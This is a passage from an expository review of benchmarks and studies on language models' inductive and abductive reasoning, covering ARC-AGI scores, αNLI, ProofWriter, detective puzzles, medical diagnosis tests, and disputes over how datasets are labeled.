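One study tested models on invented variants of chess, poker, a dice game and blackjack. Each mixed ordinary rules with strange ones, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. Models saw a short record of play, typically 10 to 12 moves in chess, and had to state the rules. Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one of the strange chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason at length before answering, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The other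 games showed similar gaps.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each step of reasoning updates a guess m about the right answer y*:

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γₖ[αₖ(y* − mₖ₋₁) + εₖ]

α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the step addresses what is still wrong with the guess, ε is random error, and γ is how far the guess moves. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − γα and adds some noise, so a useful step shrinks the error and a misleading one, with α below zero, increases it. Jin and colleagues derive from this that the expected error falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is a best length.

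The idea that a bad step can spoil what follows is sensible, but it is doubtful that a best length exists. If α and γ are constant and positive, with γ below 1, the leftover error and the noise together approach a fixed level without reversing direction. The rise in error would have to come from an extra term that the paper adds for variation in step quality.

The actual mistakes also give little reason to think that length was the main problem. When annotators reviewed the failures of three reasoning models, stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% in every game. The most common mistake, at 40% to 61% of failures, was doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as treating card suits as numbers. These models, whose training relied heavily on mathematics, seem to have treated the games as math problems. They also generalized from too few examples and invented rules that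 nothing in the record supported.

The accuracy gap could also have other causes, because Jin and colleagues compared different models rather than switching the chain of thought on and off within one model. Two of their four reasoning models have 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size. The poor results of OpenAI's o3 are harder to explain this way, since it was one of the strongest models available.

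GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the true rule, even though it was one of the models being compared. Some of its judgments are questionable. For example, one blackjack rule was that a pair of different suits loses. GPT-4o rejected the answer "a hand with a pair loses" because it left out the suits, but the two rules are equivalent in a single deck, where two cards of the same rank always have different suits.

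Jin and colleagues also undid much of the harm while keeping the chain of thought. They told the models to list the relevant objects, propose rules and then check them. They also showed the models worked examples without arithmetic and capped the reasoning at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In chess and dice, accuracy on several strange rules rose by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models ended up ahead of the others. The harm to induction came from a particular way of reasoning that the models of early 2025 used by default.

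### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known induction test is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. In an easy puzzle, every input might contain several shapes and every output only the largest. The rule is different each time, so memorizing old puzzles helps only a little, and lucky guesses are very unlikely because every cell has to be right.

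Solvers aren't told what kind of rule to look for, so many different rules can fit the examples, just as many can fit the sequence 2, 4, 8. The answer key can treat one answer as correct only because people who study the examples tend to settle on the same rule.

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and the record was still only 39% in June 2024, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same type, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest, which limits the hardware entrants can use, scored 24%. The results of the 2026 contest came out on December 4. The winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026),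 in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a different kind of test. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, and the player has to find out both the rules and the goal by trying things. These are some of ARC Prize's results for all three versions, in percent:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
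| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The best models have essentially solved the first two versions, so language models can find unfamiliar rules from a few examples. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on the third version, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Models beat that version within months.

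But an ARC-AGI-3 score only partly measures induction. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, and of these only modeling corresponds to finding a rule. Inkling 2 Small solves almost none of ARC-AGI-3, but it solves most of ARC-AGI-2, so it is evidently good at finding rules when someone else has chosen the examples.

Scores also depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry only its own notes from one move to the next. An alternative setup also preserves its earlier reasoning. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, the top model of the GPT-6 family, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the alternative. The near-perfect scores in the table depend on the alternative setup. In the standard setup, Faisal gives 81.2%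 for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had found the same thing in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. A model that no longer has its reasons for ruling out a hypothesis will keep retesting it, however good it is at induction.

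The GPT-6 Astra results are also relevant to whether long reasoning hurts. In the standard setup, more reasoning effort raised its score from 38.6% at medium to 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. Jin and colleagues didn't compare effort levels within one model, as this test does. In the more generous setup, effort made almost no difference because the scores were already above 98%.

Many strong contest entries now find and apply rules in separate steps, much as SolverLearner does. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-2 system in which several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and no internet access. For ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed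 rules and rejected hypotheses. This is closer to how a scientist works than answering from a fixed set of examples, but the score reflects the whole system, not just the model's ability to think of rules.

### Seeing the grid

Some failures on grid puzzles come from perception. Language models usually receive the grid as text, with one number per cell, row by row. A horizontal line appears as a run of identical numbers, but the numbers in a vertical line are separated by other cells in the text. People would also struggle with puzzles in this format.

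In 2023, Yudong Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 easy ARC puzzles written as text, and it solved only 13. When another program first identified the objects in each grid and described them to GPT-4, it solved nearly twice as many. The rules were the same, so it had failed the additional puzzles because it couldn't make out the objects. With these descriptions, it still failed about half of the 50 puzzles.

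In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave models simple ARC-style puzzles both as text and as images, and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. With text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. With images, accuracy dropped sharply, though many of the rules the models stated were the intended ones. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules with text and understated it with images.

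Perception can't explain every failure, because the models of early 2025 also failed on InductionBench, which has no pictures. Plain strings may still cause some problems with perception, because language models read text as tokens, which can cover several letters. A model that receives "baab" as a single token has to work out the letters before it can tell which follows which.

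## Abduction: proposing and choosing explanations

Abduction starts from an observation and arrives at a hypothesis that would explain it. Peirce later gave it a general form, which Salimi and colleagues discuss in their survey *Wiring the 'Why'*:

1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So we have reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose a browser shows an error page. We would expect an error page if the Wi-Fi were down, so we suspect that it is. Peirce deliberately kept this conclusion weak. He held that deduction proves that something must be so, while abduction merely suggests that it may be.

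Logicians often use a stricter version. Given a background theory T and an observation O, a hypothesis H explains O if:

- T and H are consistent, so they could both be true
- T and H together entail O, written T ∪ {H} ⊨ O
- H is preferable to its rivals, for instance because it is simpler

Without the consistency condition, any hypothesis that contradicted T would explain everything, because contradictory premises entail every statement. Without the preference, O could explain itself, because "the page shows an error" entails itself.

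The entailment condition is convenient for testers because a program can check it, but it fits ordinary explanations badly. A dead Wi-Fi connection can explain an error page without entailing it, since the browser might have shown a saved copy of the site instead. Entailment also isn't enough for an explanation. If storms always follow a falling barometer, a falling barometer entails a storm but doesn't explain it.

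### Generating and selecting

Peirce's form does not explain where A comes from. A already appears in the second line, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of it beforehand. Peirce described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. Most scholars think he mainly meant forming one, and he did call abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new ideas".

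In 1965, the philosopher Gilbert Harman used the term "inference to the best explanation" for accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any competing one. He said that judging which explanation is best involves considerations such as simplicity, plausibility and how much is explained, but declined to say exactly how they work. Peter Lipton later split the process into two stages, in which we think of a few plausible explanations and then pick the best one. If nobody has thought of the true explanation, the one we pick will be false.

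Salimi and colleagues use Lipton's two stages to sort tests of language models into hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection. Researchers call both "abduction", which may be part of why they disagree about how good models are at it. Luo and colleagues suggested in 2023 that abduction was the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, while Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found in 2025 that models often struggled with it despite being strong at deduction.

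### Two sentences and a gap

The best-known selection test is αNLI (abductive natural language inference). *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it along with ART, the dataset of short stories it draws on. Each question gives the beginning and end of a story and two versions of what happened in between. In one question, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The two versions are that the cashier was rude and that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

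The right answer is the hypothesis h that is more probable given both observations. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) · P(h | O₁)

The first factor is how strongly we would expect Carl's frustration if the hypothesis were true, given what he came for. The second is how likely the hypothesis was before we knew he was frustrated. For a random shopper, a rude cashier is a much better explanation of frustration than the tortilla selection. The missing tortillas become the better explanation only when we consider Carl's goal and mood together.

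To write the options, Bhagavatula and colleagues had one group of online workers fill in the middle of each story. Other workers changed up to five words to make each version implausible. An algorithm kept the pairs that were hard for BERT, a 2018 language model, to tell apart. This filtering cut BERT's accuracy from over 88% to 68.9%, compared with 91.4% for people.

Even after filtering, BERT got most of its score from shortcuts. A version given only the two hypotheses scored 59.5%, and one also given the story's ending scored 66.6%. Adding the beginning raised the score by only about two more points. The full score is therefore roughly what one would expect from a model that was given Carl's frustration but not the tortillas.

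The answer key has problems too. In another ART story, Jenny leaves a window open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess. The expected explanation is that a thief broke into the house. *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) points out that this explains the mess only if "the house" is Jenny's. Most readers will assume it is, but many items depend on such unstated assumptions, and people don't all make the same ones. This may be one reason the majority of three human judges disagreed with the key on about one question in twelve.

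Models are now close to the human score. The benchmark study in *Wiring the 'Why'* tested eleven models with one fixed prompt per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o tied for the best score at 87.2%. In AbductionBench, Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 94% on a sample of 50 questions. Some evidence also suggests that people and models find the same questions demanding. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) measured the accuracy and reaction times of 120 people on ART items and found that their effort aligned with that of reasoning models.

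ART also has a generation version, in which the model writes the middle of the story itself. Results conflict on whether writing explanations is harder than choosing them. In AbductionBench, the average score for writing was less than half that for choosing, but in the survey, GPT-5.4 did better at writing explanations (94.0%) than at choosing them (87.2%).

Most of this disagreement probably comes from the scoring. AbductionBench counts an explanation as correct only if it matches the reference, and it is hard to guess which explanation a particular person wrote. The survey's judge, also a language model, checks whether the explanation is a valid link between the two observations. "All the flour tortillas were moldy" would explain Carl's frustration, so it should pass the survey's test, but it would fail AbductionBench's if the reference said that the store had only corn ones. The two studies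 also used different models, but in the survey even Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote valid explanations 64.6% of the time. So ART gives little reason to think that proposing an explanation is harder than choosing one.

### Missing facts

Other tests write out the whole background theory, so that a program can check the answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, give the model some facts and rules and a statement that doesn't follow from them. The model has to find a fact that would make it follow. Here is a question adapted from one of their examples:

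> Charlie is big. Blue people are kind. Kind people are young. Anyone who is big and young is quiet. What else would have to be true for it to follow that Charlie is quiet?

"Charlie is young" is enough with one rule application, "Charlie is kind" with two, and "Charlie is blue" with three. The correct answer is the set of all three statements.

Tafjord and colleagues built the answer key with a program that listed every possible fact and tested whether adding it made the statement provable. Their definition keeps the entailment condition and rules out adding the statement itself, but it doesn't require consistency or rank explanations. Being young and being blue therefore count as equally good explanations of why Charlie is quiet. The task is mostly deduction run backward, and like deduction, it gets harder as proofs get deeper. The language model they trained on this task found 99% of the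 missing facts that completed a one-step proof and 78% of those that completed a five-step proof.

*AbductionRules* (2022) is a similar test in which the model must supply exactly one missing fact. The abductive part of NeuLR, a set of logic questions from 2025, is another such test. The table gives the percentage scores of four of the models in the survey on all three tests. F1 gives partial credit for finding some of the facts.

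| Model | AbductionRules | NeuLR | ProofWriter, whole set | ProofWriter, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 42.8 | 7.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 52.4 | 14.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 70.8 | 21.5 | 61.6 |

GPT-5.4 gets nearly all of the AbductionRules questions right but only about a fifth of the ProofWriter questions, though both tasks require finding facts that would complete a proof. Salimi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the number of valid answers. For ProofWriter, the model must list every fact that would complete the proof on its own, and its answer has to match the whole set. If the valid answers were "young", "kind" and "blue", a model that missed "blue" would score zero on that question.

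All-or-nothing scoring can't be the only cause, because GPT-5.4's F1 is also well short of perfect. The model got 29% of the NeuLR questions wrong, even though a single fact is enough for each. Depth probably matters too, since the survey took equal numbers of ProofWriter questions from depths one to five.

Language models can do this task. In 2020, Tafjord and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion parameters that got the whole set right 93.5% of the time. That model had trained on thousands of similar questions, and more of its test questions were shallow, whereas GPT-5.4 had only the instructions. Someone asking whether a model can do abduction would reach very different conclusions from these two scores.

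### Mysteries and diagnoses

True Detective, which Maksym Del and Mark Fishel released in 2023, consists of 191 long detective puzzles, each with a list of possible answers. Salimi and colleagues reproduce a puzzle that takes place in the men's department of a store. Leon, the salesman, keeps track of his customers all morning. At 10:36, he sees Louis walk back to his dressing room. At 10:45, Justin goes into the fitting room with a green sweater, and at 11:04 he leaves without buying it. At 11:10, Leon finds Louis stabbed to death. The other suspects are Ed, who left the fitting room before 10:30, Gene, who never tried anything on, and George, who spent the crucial minutes at the cash register.

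The murderer is Justin. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, worked through the timeline and called Justin a likely suspect. It then wrote that it needed to check the security footage, which it could not do, and answered "Ed".

Whether this is abduction is debatable. If Leon's account is complete and the murderer had to enter the fitting room after 10:36, then the premises entail that Justin did it. WHODUNIT, a similar benchmark mentioned in the survey, presents finding the culprit as a test of deduction. Salimi and colleagues count it as abduction because the solver infers the hidden story that best explains the clues. The same mystery could reasonably be classified as either, depending on how much the reader has to assume.

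GPT-5.4 had the survey's best score on True Detective, 42.9%. The average person solves 47%, and the best human solvers get more than 80%. In AbductionBench, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 73.3% on 50 of these puzzles. With so few puzzles, that figure could be off by about 12 points either way, but the improvement is too big to be chance.

Case length seems to cause much of the difficulty. AbductionBench also tested Jev, a commercial system that picks from a list of options without writing text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART's two-sentence stories, about the same as the large language models, but only 36.0% on True Detective.

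Medical diagnosis gives the clearest comparison of choosing and proposing. DDXPlus, a 2022 dataset by Arsène Fansi Tchango and colleagues, contains patient records with a correct diagnosis and a list of plausible alternatives. In one version of the survey's test, the model ranks diagnoses from a supplied list. In the other, it writes down the three most likely diagnoses without a list. These are the results in percent:

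| Model | List supplied: correct diagnosis ranked first | List supplied: correct diagnosis in top three | No list: correct diagnosis among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.7 | 70.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.0 | 93.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 96.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.8 | 98.7 | 63.0 |

Every model in the survey did much worse without the list, and Salimi and colleagues call this their clearest evidence of a gap between selection and generation. This comparison is better than the one on ART because both versions use the same kind of patient and require the same diagnosis.

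The list also helps in ways unrelated to thinking of explanations. It gives the model the exact name of the disease. When there is no list, the judge accepts synonyms but rejects any broader or narrower diagnosis, so a model that wrote "pneumonia" when the record named a particular type of pneumonia would get no credit, though a doctor might consider the answer nearly right. A list also lets the model guess, which helps more when the list is short, but the survey doesn't give its length. Difficulty thinking of explanations therefore probably accounts for less than the full 36-point gap, but nobody has measured how much less.

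### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Many good explanations don't match a reference answer, so some researchers try to evaluate explanations without one. GEAR, which Kaiyu He and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores a set of hypotheses together on whether they fit the observations (consistency), whether they make predictions about new cases (generalizability), and how much those predictions differ from one another (diversity).

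For example, suppose a model is given the sequence 2, 4, 8 and proposes "double the number each time", "the nth number is n² − n + 2", and "the first three numbers are 2, 4 and 8". All three are consistent with the sequence. The last one doesn't generalize, because it gives no fourth number. The first two add diversity, because they predict different fourth numbers, 16 and 14.

GEAR avoids punishing a model for having a different idea from the tester's. But these three criteria don't include plausibility. The formula from the last section, which continues the sequence with any number c, would supply an endless stream of consistent, general and diverse hypotheses, nearly all of them absurd. He and colleagues also run separate tests on hidden cases, which helps but brings back a kind of answer key. GEAR is also limited to hypotheses that can run as code, so it can't score explanations of Jenny's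 messy house. (Its tasks, which involve learning rules from examples, would count as induction by the definitions used here.)

For explanations in ordinary prose, the choice of metric can change which model looks best. UNcommonsense, a 2024 dataset, tests how well models explain unlikely outcomes. In one story, someone dances terribly at a club and breaks a friend's toe, and the friends decide to keep inviting them because they are so much fun. The sample explanation is that the friends found the dancing hilarious. In the survey, DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations were closest in meaning to the ones people had written. But when a language model compared each explanation with a human one, it rated GPT-5.4's better 84% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's better 55% of the time. An explanation that resembles a human one isn't necessarily good, though a language model judge might also favor the way other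 models write.

### When writing out steps helps

AbductionBench is broader than any of these tests, with 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and materials science. The model receives all the evidence at once in 21 datasets, receives it in a fixed sequence in one, and has to request it in the other five. The eight language models tested are mostly small or built for speed. Four are small enough to run locally, and none is among the strongest models of autumn 2026.

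Salimi and colleagues ran each model with and without chain of thought on the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at once. They conclude that chain of thought helps when a model has to derive an explanation by chaining premises or findings, and often hurts when the model proposes hypotheses freely. For example, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3% to 68.0% on NeuLR and from 23.3% to 42.7% on diagnosing published medical cases. It lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7% on proposing mechanisms in materials research.

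The evidence that chain of thought helps with derivations is stronger than the evidence that it hurts free hypothesis generation. Each dataset contributes only 50 problems, so GPT-5.6-Luna's drop is about six problems. The largest drop, Gemma-4-E4B's fall to 2.7% on UniADILR, comes from a test of formal rules that AbductionBench puts in the same category as NeuLR and ProofWriter. The type of task can't explain why chain of thought had opposite effects on two models on ProofWriter, where it more than tripled Gemma-4-E2B's score but cut the larger Gemma-4-E4B's from 39.3% to 17.3%.

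Accuracy also tends to be lower when the chain is longer. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. On long inputs, it scored 27.5% with no chain of thought, 85.8% with three or four steps and 33.3% with eight. The 27.5% covers all the long cases, while the 85.8% covers only those where the model stopped after three or four steps, which were probably the easier ones. The difference is therefore not evidence that capping the chain at four steps would triple the model's accuracy.

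A separate language model also rated the content of each chain. Correct and incorrect chains were equally likely to start with the evidence and work toward a hypothesis. In one ART question, for example, GPT-5.6-Luna more or less gave its choice at the start and justified it afterward, while Gemma-4-31B went through both options before choosing, and both answered correctly. Correct chains mentioned 72% of the observations in the question, compared with 61% for incorrect chains.

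### Evidence that arrives in stages

Doctors and detectives rarely have all the evidence at the start. In the AthenaBench part of AbductionBench, the model has to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn.

The models almost never corrected themselves. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from correct to wrong. Only 79 episodes, including those seven, ended with the right answer, so the models named the same wrong group throughout at least 242 episodes.

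Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, or keeping the first explanation regardless of later evidence. They may be right, but a lack of knowledge would produce the same pattern. A model that has never learned which group uses a certain hacking technique can't benefit from reading about it. The evidence also arrives in a fixed order, starting with the attacker's profile and motivation, so the first turn may be the most informative. Shuffling the order would help distinguish these explanations. Changing an answer doesn't necessarily improve it either, as the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, switched groups in 48% of its episodes and never found the right one.

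When models have to ask for evidence, episodes that began with a relevant question or test ended in a correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. Only 35% of episodes began with one, and later questions were less likely to be relevant. Some of the gap in accuracy is bound to come from the difficulty of the case, since an easy case makes it easier both to ask a good question and to find the answer.

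Diagnosis seems to be much harder when the model has to ask for the evidence. In this version of DDXPlus, no model chose the right diagnosis more than 44% of the time, although GPT-5.4 had ranked it first in 80% of cases when the survey supplied the findings. But Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models, scored highest, while Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had the highest average across AbductionBench, got 22%. The replies come from a keyword search of the patient's recorded answers, so success may depend partly on phrasing questions so that the search can match them.

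AbductionBench also tested models with their built-in reasoning turned off or at its minimum, and each model attempted every case only once. Limiting reasoning is a serious handicap in a task that consists of keeping track of hypotheses. In ARC-AGI-3, where a player also has to decide what to try next, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. AbductionBench's results may therefore be weak evidence of how well a reasoning model would investigate a case.

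## Where induction ends and abduction begins

Researchers often disagree about whether a test requires induction or abduction, and philosophers disagree about where the boundary lies. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues call the relationship between the two highly contentious and cite the philosopher Stathis Psillos on whether "absolute, Platonic ideals of abduction and induction" exist.

### Whether one contains the other

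Salimi and colleagues credit Gilbert Harman with the view that generalizing from observed cases is a special case of inference to the best explanation. With Peirce's beans, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A handful of white beans justifies the conclusion that the whole bag is white only if that is more believable than the alternatives, such as that someone put the white beans on top.
2. "The whole bag is white" and "someone put the white beans on top" are competing explanations of the white handful.
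3. Accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its competitors is inference to the best explanation.
4. So the conclusion about the bag is an inference to the best explanation.

The second step is doubtful because the color of the other beans in a bag doesn't explain why any one bean is white. Someone defending Harman can answer that the hypothesis explains the draw, since any handful from an all-white bag would have been white. But induction also includes predictions, and "the next bean will be white" doesn't explain why the beans already drawn are white. Harman's view covers such predictions only if people reach them by first accepting a rule, and the MIRAGE results suggest that language models often make predictions without doing so.

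The opposite view is that abduction is a form of induction. Salimi and colleagues trace this view partly to John Stuart Mill, whose influence led many people to call every method of finding causes "induction", and partly to a broad definition of induction as any inference that expands knowledge under uncertainty. Abduction fits that definition, so the argument is valid, but the definition also covers almost every other inference that isn't deductive.

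Abduction can depend on induction without being a form of it, just as a calculation can use measured values without being a measurement. For example, when a page won't load, we suspect the Wi-Fi because past outages came with error pages, a regularity we learned by induction.

Others separate the two by the form of the hypothesis, which is a general rule in induction and a particular fact in abduction. Sun and Saparov (2025) draw this distinction in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, an earlier version of their study. They treat both kinds of reasoning as ways of explaining observations, so one can accept the distinction and still agree with Harman. Replacing "particular fact" with "cause" would make the two categories overlap, because "this virus causes rashes" is both a general rule and a claim about a cause.

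### A sequence, a grid and a new disease

In the earlier sequence 2, 4, 8, "each number is double the one before" is a general rule, so inferring it counts as induction if the two are divided by form. "The person who wrote this doubled the number each time" is a particular fact that explains the same numbers, which makes it abduction. The label changes with the wording, although the reasoning is the same. On Harman's view, both are the same kind of inference. His view also fits how people choose between doubling and n² − n + 2, since both rules produce these numbers but doubling is simpler.

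Grid puzzles make Harman's view look even stronger. If every output keeps only the largest shape, it is because a designer used that rule to make the outputs. The rule therefore explains the grids, whereas "all the beans in this bag are white" doesn't explain why one bean is white. But because the rule is general, someone who separates induction from abduction by form will still call the puzzle induction.

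Sun and Saparov give a medical example that clearly separates induction from abduction. Amy and Sam both have a rash and leg pain, and doctors have diagnosed them with the same new virus. Tom has the same symptoms. We first infer by induction that the virus causes rashes and leg pain, and then infer by abduction that Tom has it.

This works because someone has already identified the virus. Suppose instead that three patients have these symptoms and test negative for every known disease. A doctor who suggests an unknown virus is proposing a general claim (the virus causes these symptoms) and a particular one (these patients have it), and needs both to explain the symptoms. The doctor can't reach this hypothesis by simple generalization, because nobody has observed a case of the virus. If we classify inferences by form, this one is both inductive and abductive. Under the broad definition, it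 counts as induction, but only in the sense that its conclusion is uncertain.

Harman's view handles these cases best, but it helps little in labeling tests because it puts nearly everything in one category. The form of the hypothesis is a better guide for labeling, since a test designer can decide in advance what form the answer should take.

### How the dispute reaches the datasets

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani et al., 2019) introduced a test of "inductive reasoning from text" made up of stories about families. In one, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and calls his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The model has to identify how Brett and Jim are related. Brett is Frank's father, so he is also Boyd's father (assuming that Frank and Boyd aren't half-brothers) and therefore Jim's grandfather.

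That is a chain of deductions, as the researchers intended. Their program generates a random family, picks a relation to ask about, and works backward through a list of kinship rules to find facts that imply it. It then turns the facts into a story using paraphrases written by crowd workers. People with training and unlimited time solved every question in a sample.

The 2019 CLUTRR paper calls the test inductive because a system has to learn the kinship rules from training stories. This made sense at the time, when researchers trained systems on short chains and tested them on longer ones. But current language models already know that a father's father is a grandfather, so a model that answers without training on CLUTRR only has to find the relations and chain them. The paper on the prototype, *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018), even describes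 the task as "deducing family relations from text".

For some systems, CLUTRR still tests induction. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a component that learns the kinship rules from answers alone and works alongside a language model whose weights stay fixed. When the component received the relations as a graph, it got every story with five to ten relations right. It missed only nine shorter stories, where CLUTRR's own rules lead to two different answers. Reading the relations from prose was much harder, and the leading reasoning models did better in that setting.

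Papers still call CLUTRR inductive even when models are no longer trained on it. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a test of induction, and *MTR* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls it "exclusively related to inductive reasoning". *MTR* extends CLUTRR with stories that contain explicit rules, such as "if Sharon's mother is Debra then Debra's sister is Lois". It classes working out from the story that Debra is Sharon's mother as induction, and applying the written rule as deduction. Both steps apply general rules to particular people, and the main difference is that the first uses kinship rules that the story leaves unstated.

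EntailmentBank has been given even more labels. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had annotators explain why the answers to 1,840 school science questions are correct. A typical step combines "light reflects off reflective objects" with "a mirror is a reflective object" to conclude that light reflects off mirrors. The model receives the final conclusion and some relevant sentences, and must supply the steps between them. The paper calls the final conclusion the "hypothesis", which may suggest abduction, but the model doesn't have to come up with it.

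Some steps look like abduction. One infers "sodium chloride is a compound" from "a compound is made of two or more elements chemically combined" and "sodium chloride is made of two elements chemically combined". This has the same form as Peirce's guess about the bag, which goes from a rule and a result to a case. The conclusion follows only because the first sentence is a definition, so anything that fits the description must be a compound.

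*A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists EntailmentBank under induction, probably by mistake. Its example of induction is that sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, so Gertrude is afraid of wolves. Its example of deduction is that Lily is a white swan and Greg is a swan, so Greg is white. These examples are the wrong way around, and swapping the two headings would put EntailmentBank under deduction, where it belongs.

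AbductionBench includes a version of EntailmentBank as a hypothesis generation task, which may be reasonable. The same tree becomes an abduction question if a designer deletes "a mirror is a reflective object" and asks what else would have to be true for light to reflect off mirrors. Searching for a proof can also involve abduction. *METGEN* (2022) presents a system that builds EntailmentBank trees with both deductive and abductive modules.

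Salimi and colleagues' survey classifies Mini-ARC, a version of the ARC puzzles on five-by-five grids, as abduction because the rule that transforms the grids explains the outputs. Most researchers would call it induction. Both labels are defensible, but someone who compares "abduction scores" and "induction scores" from different papers could end up comparing two sets of grid puzzles.

The "deduction" label is harder to defend for *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), which asked models to name the culprit in published mystery stories. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) used the same label. Fictional detectives call their reasoning "deduction", but in "A Case of Identity", one of the *WHODUNIT* stories, Sherlock Holmes catches James Windibank partly because two typed letters have the same small defects. The best explanation is that both came from Windibank's typewriter, but another machine could have had the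 same defects, so the inference is abductive.

GPT-4o named the right culprit 82.7% of the time, but it may have done so without making any of these inferences. Gupta acknowledges that the stories, including their solutions, were most likely in the models' training data. Accuracy fell when Gupta swapped the characters' names, which is consistent with models recalling the answers. Gupta also doesn't mention removing the scene in which the detective names the culprit. If the scene was left in, a model could copy the answer from it.

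| Dataset | What the model has to supply | Published label | Label by form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR, without training | A relation that follows from the story | Induction (Sinha and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Deduction |
| EntailmentBank, original task | Steps from known facts to a given conclusion | Induction (Peng and colleagues) | Deduction |
| Mini-ARC | A rule that fits pairs of grids | Abduction (Salimi and colleagues) | Induction |
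| WHODUNIT | The culprit | Deduction (Gupta) | Abduction, if the model hasn't memorized the story |

### Testing both in one question

Sun and Saparov built their test, InAbHyD, so that one question can require both kinds of inference. Here is one of their examples in condensed form:

> Amy, Barbara, Debra, Edward and Pamela are dalpists. Dalpists are liquid, moderate and brown. We observe that Barbara, Debra and Edward are rainy, that Jerry is liquid, moderate and brown, and that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rompuses. What would explain these observations?

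The intended answer has three parts:

- Dalpists are rainy. This is induction from Barbara, Debra and Edward.
- Jerry is a dalpist. This is abduction, because it would explain why Jerry is liquid, moderate and brown.
- Dalpists are rompuses. This link between classes counts as both.

The parts also depend on each other. Amy and Pamela are the only known dalpists among the rompuses. Jerry becomes a third example only after we conclude that Jerry is a dalpist.

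A model could also "explain" the nine observations by repeating them. Sun and Saparov accept this as technically valid, so it would earn full marks on their lenient score but not on their strict one. A third score measures parsimony, or how much each hypothesis explains:

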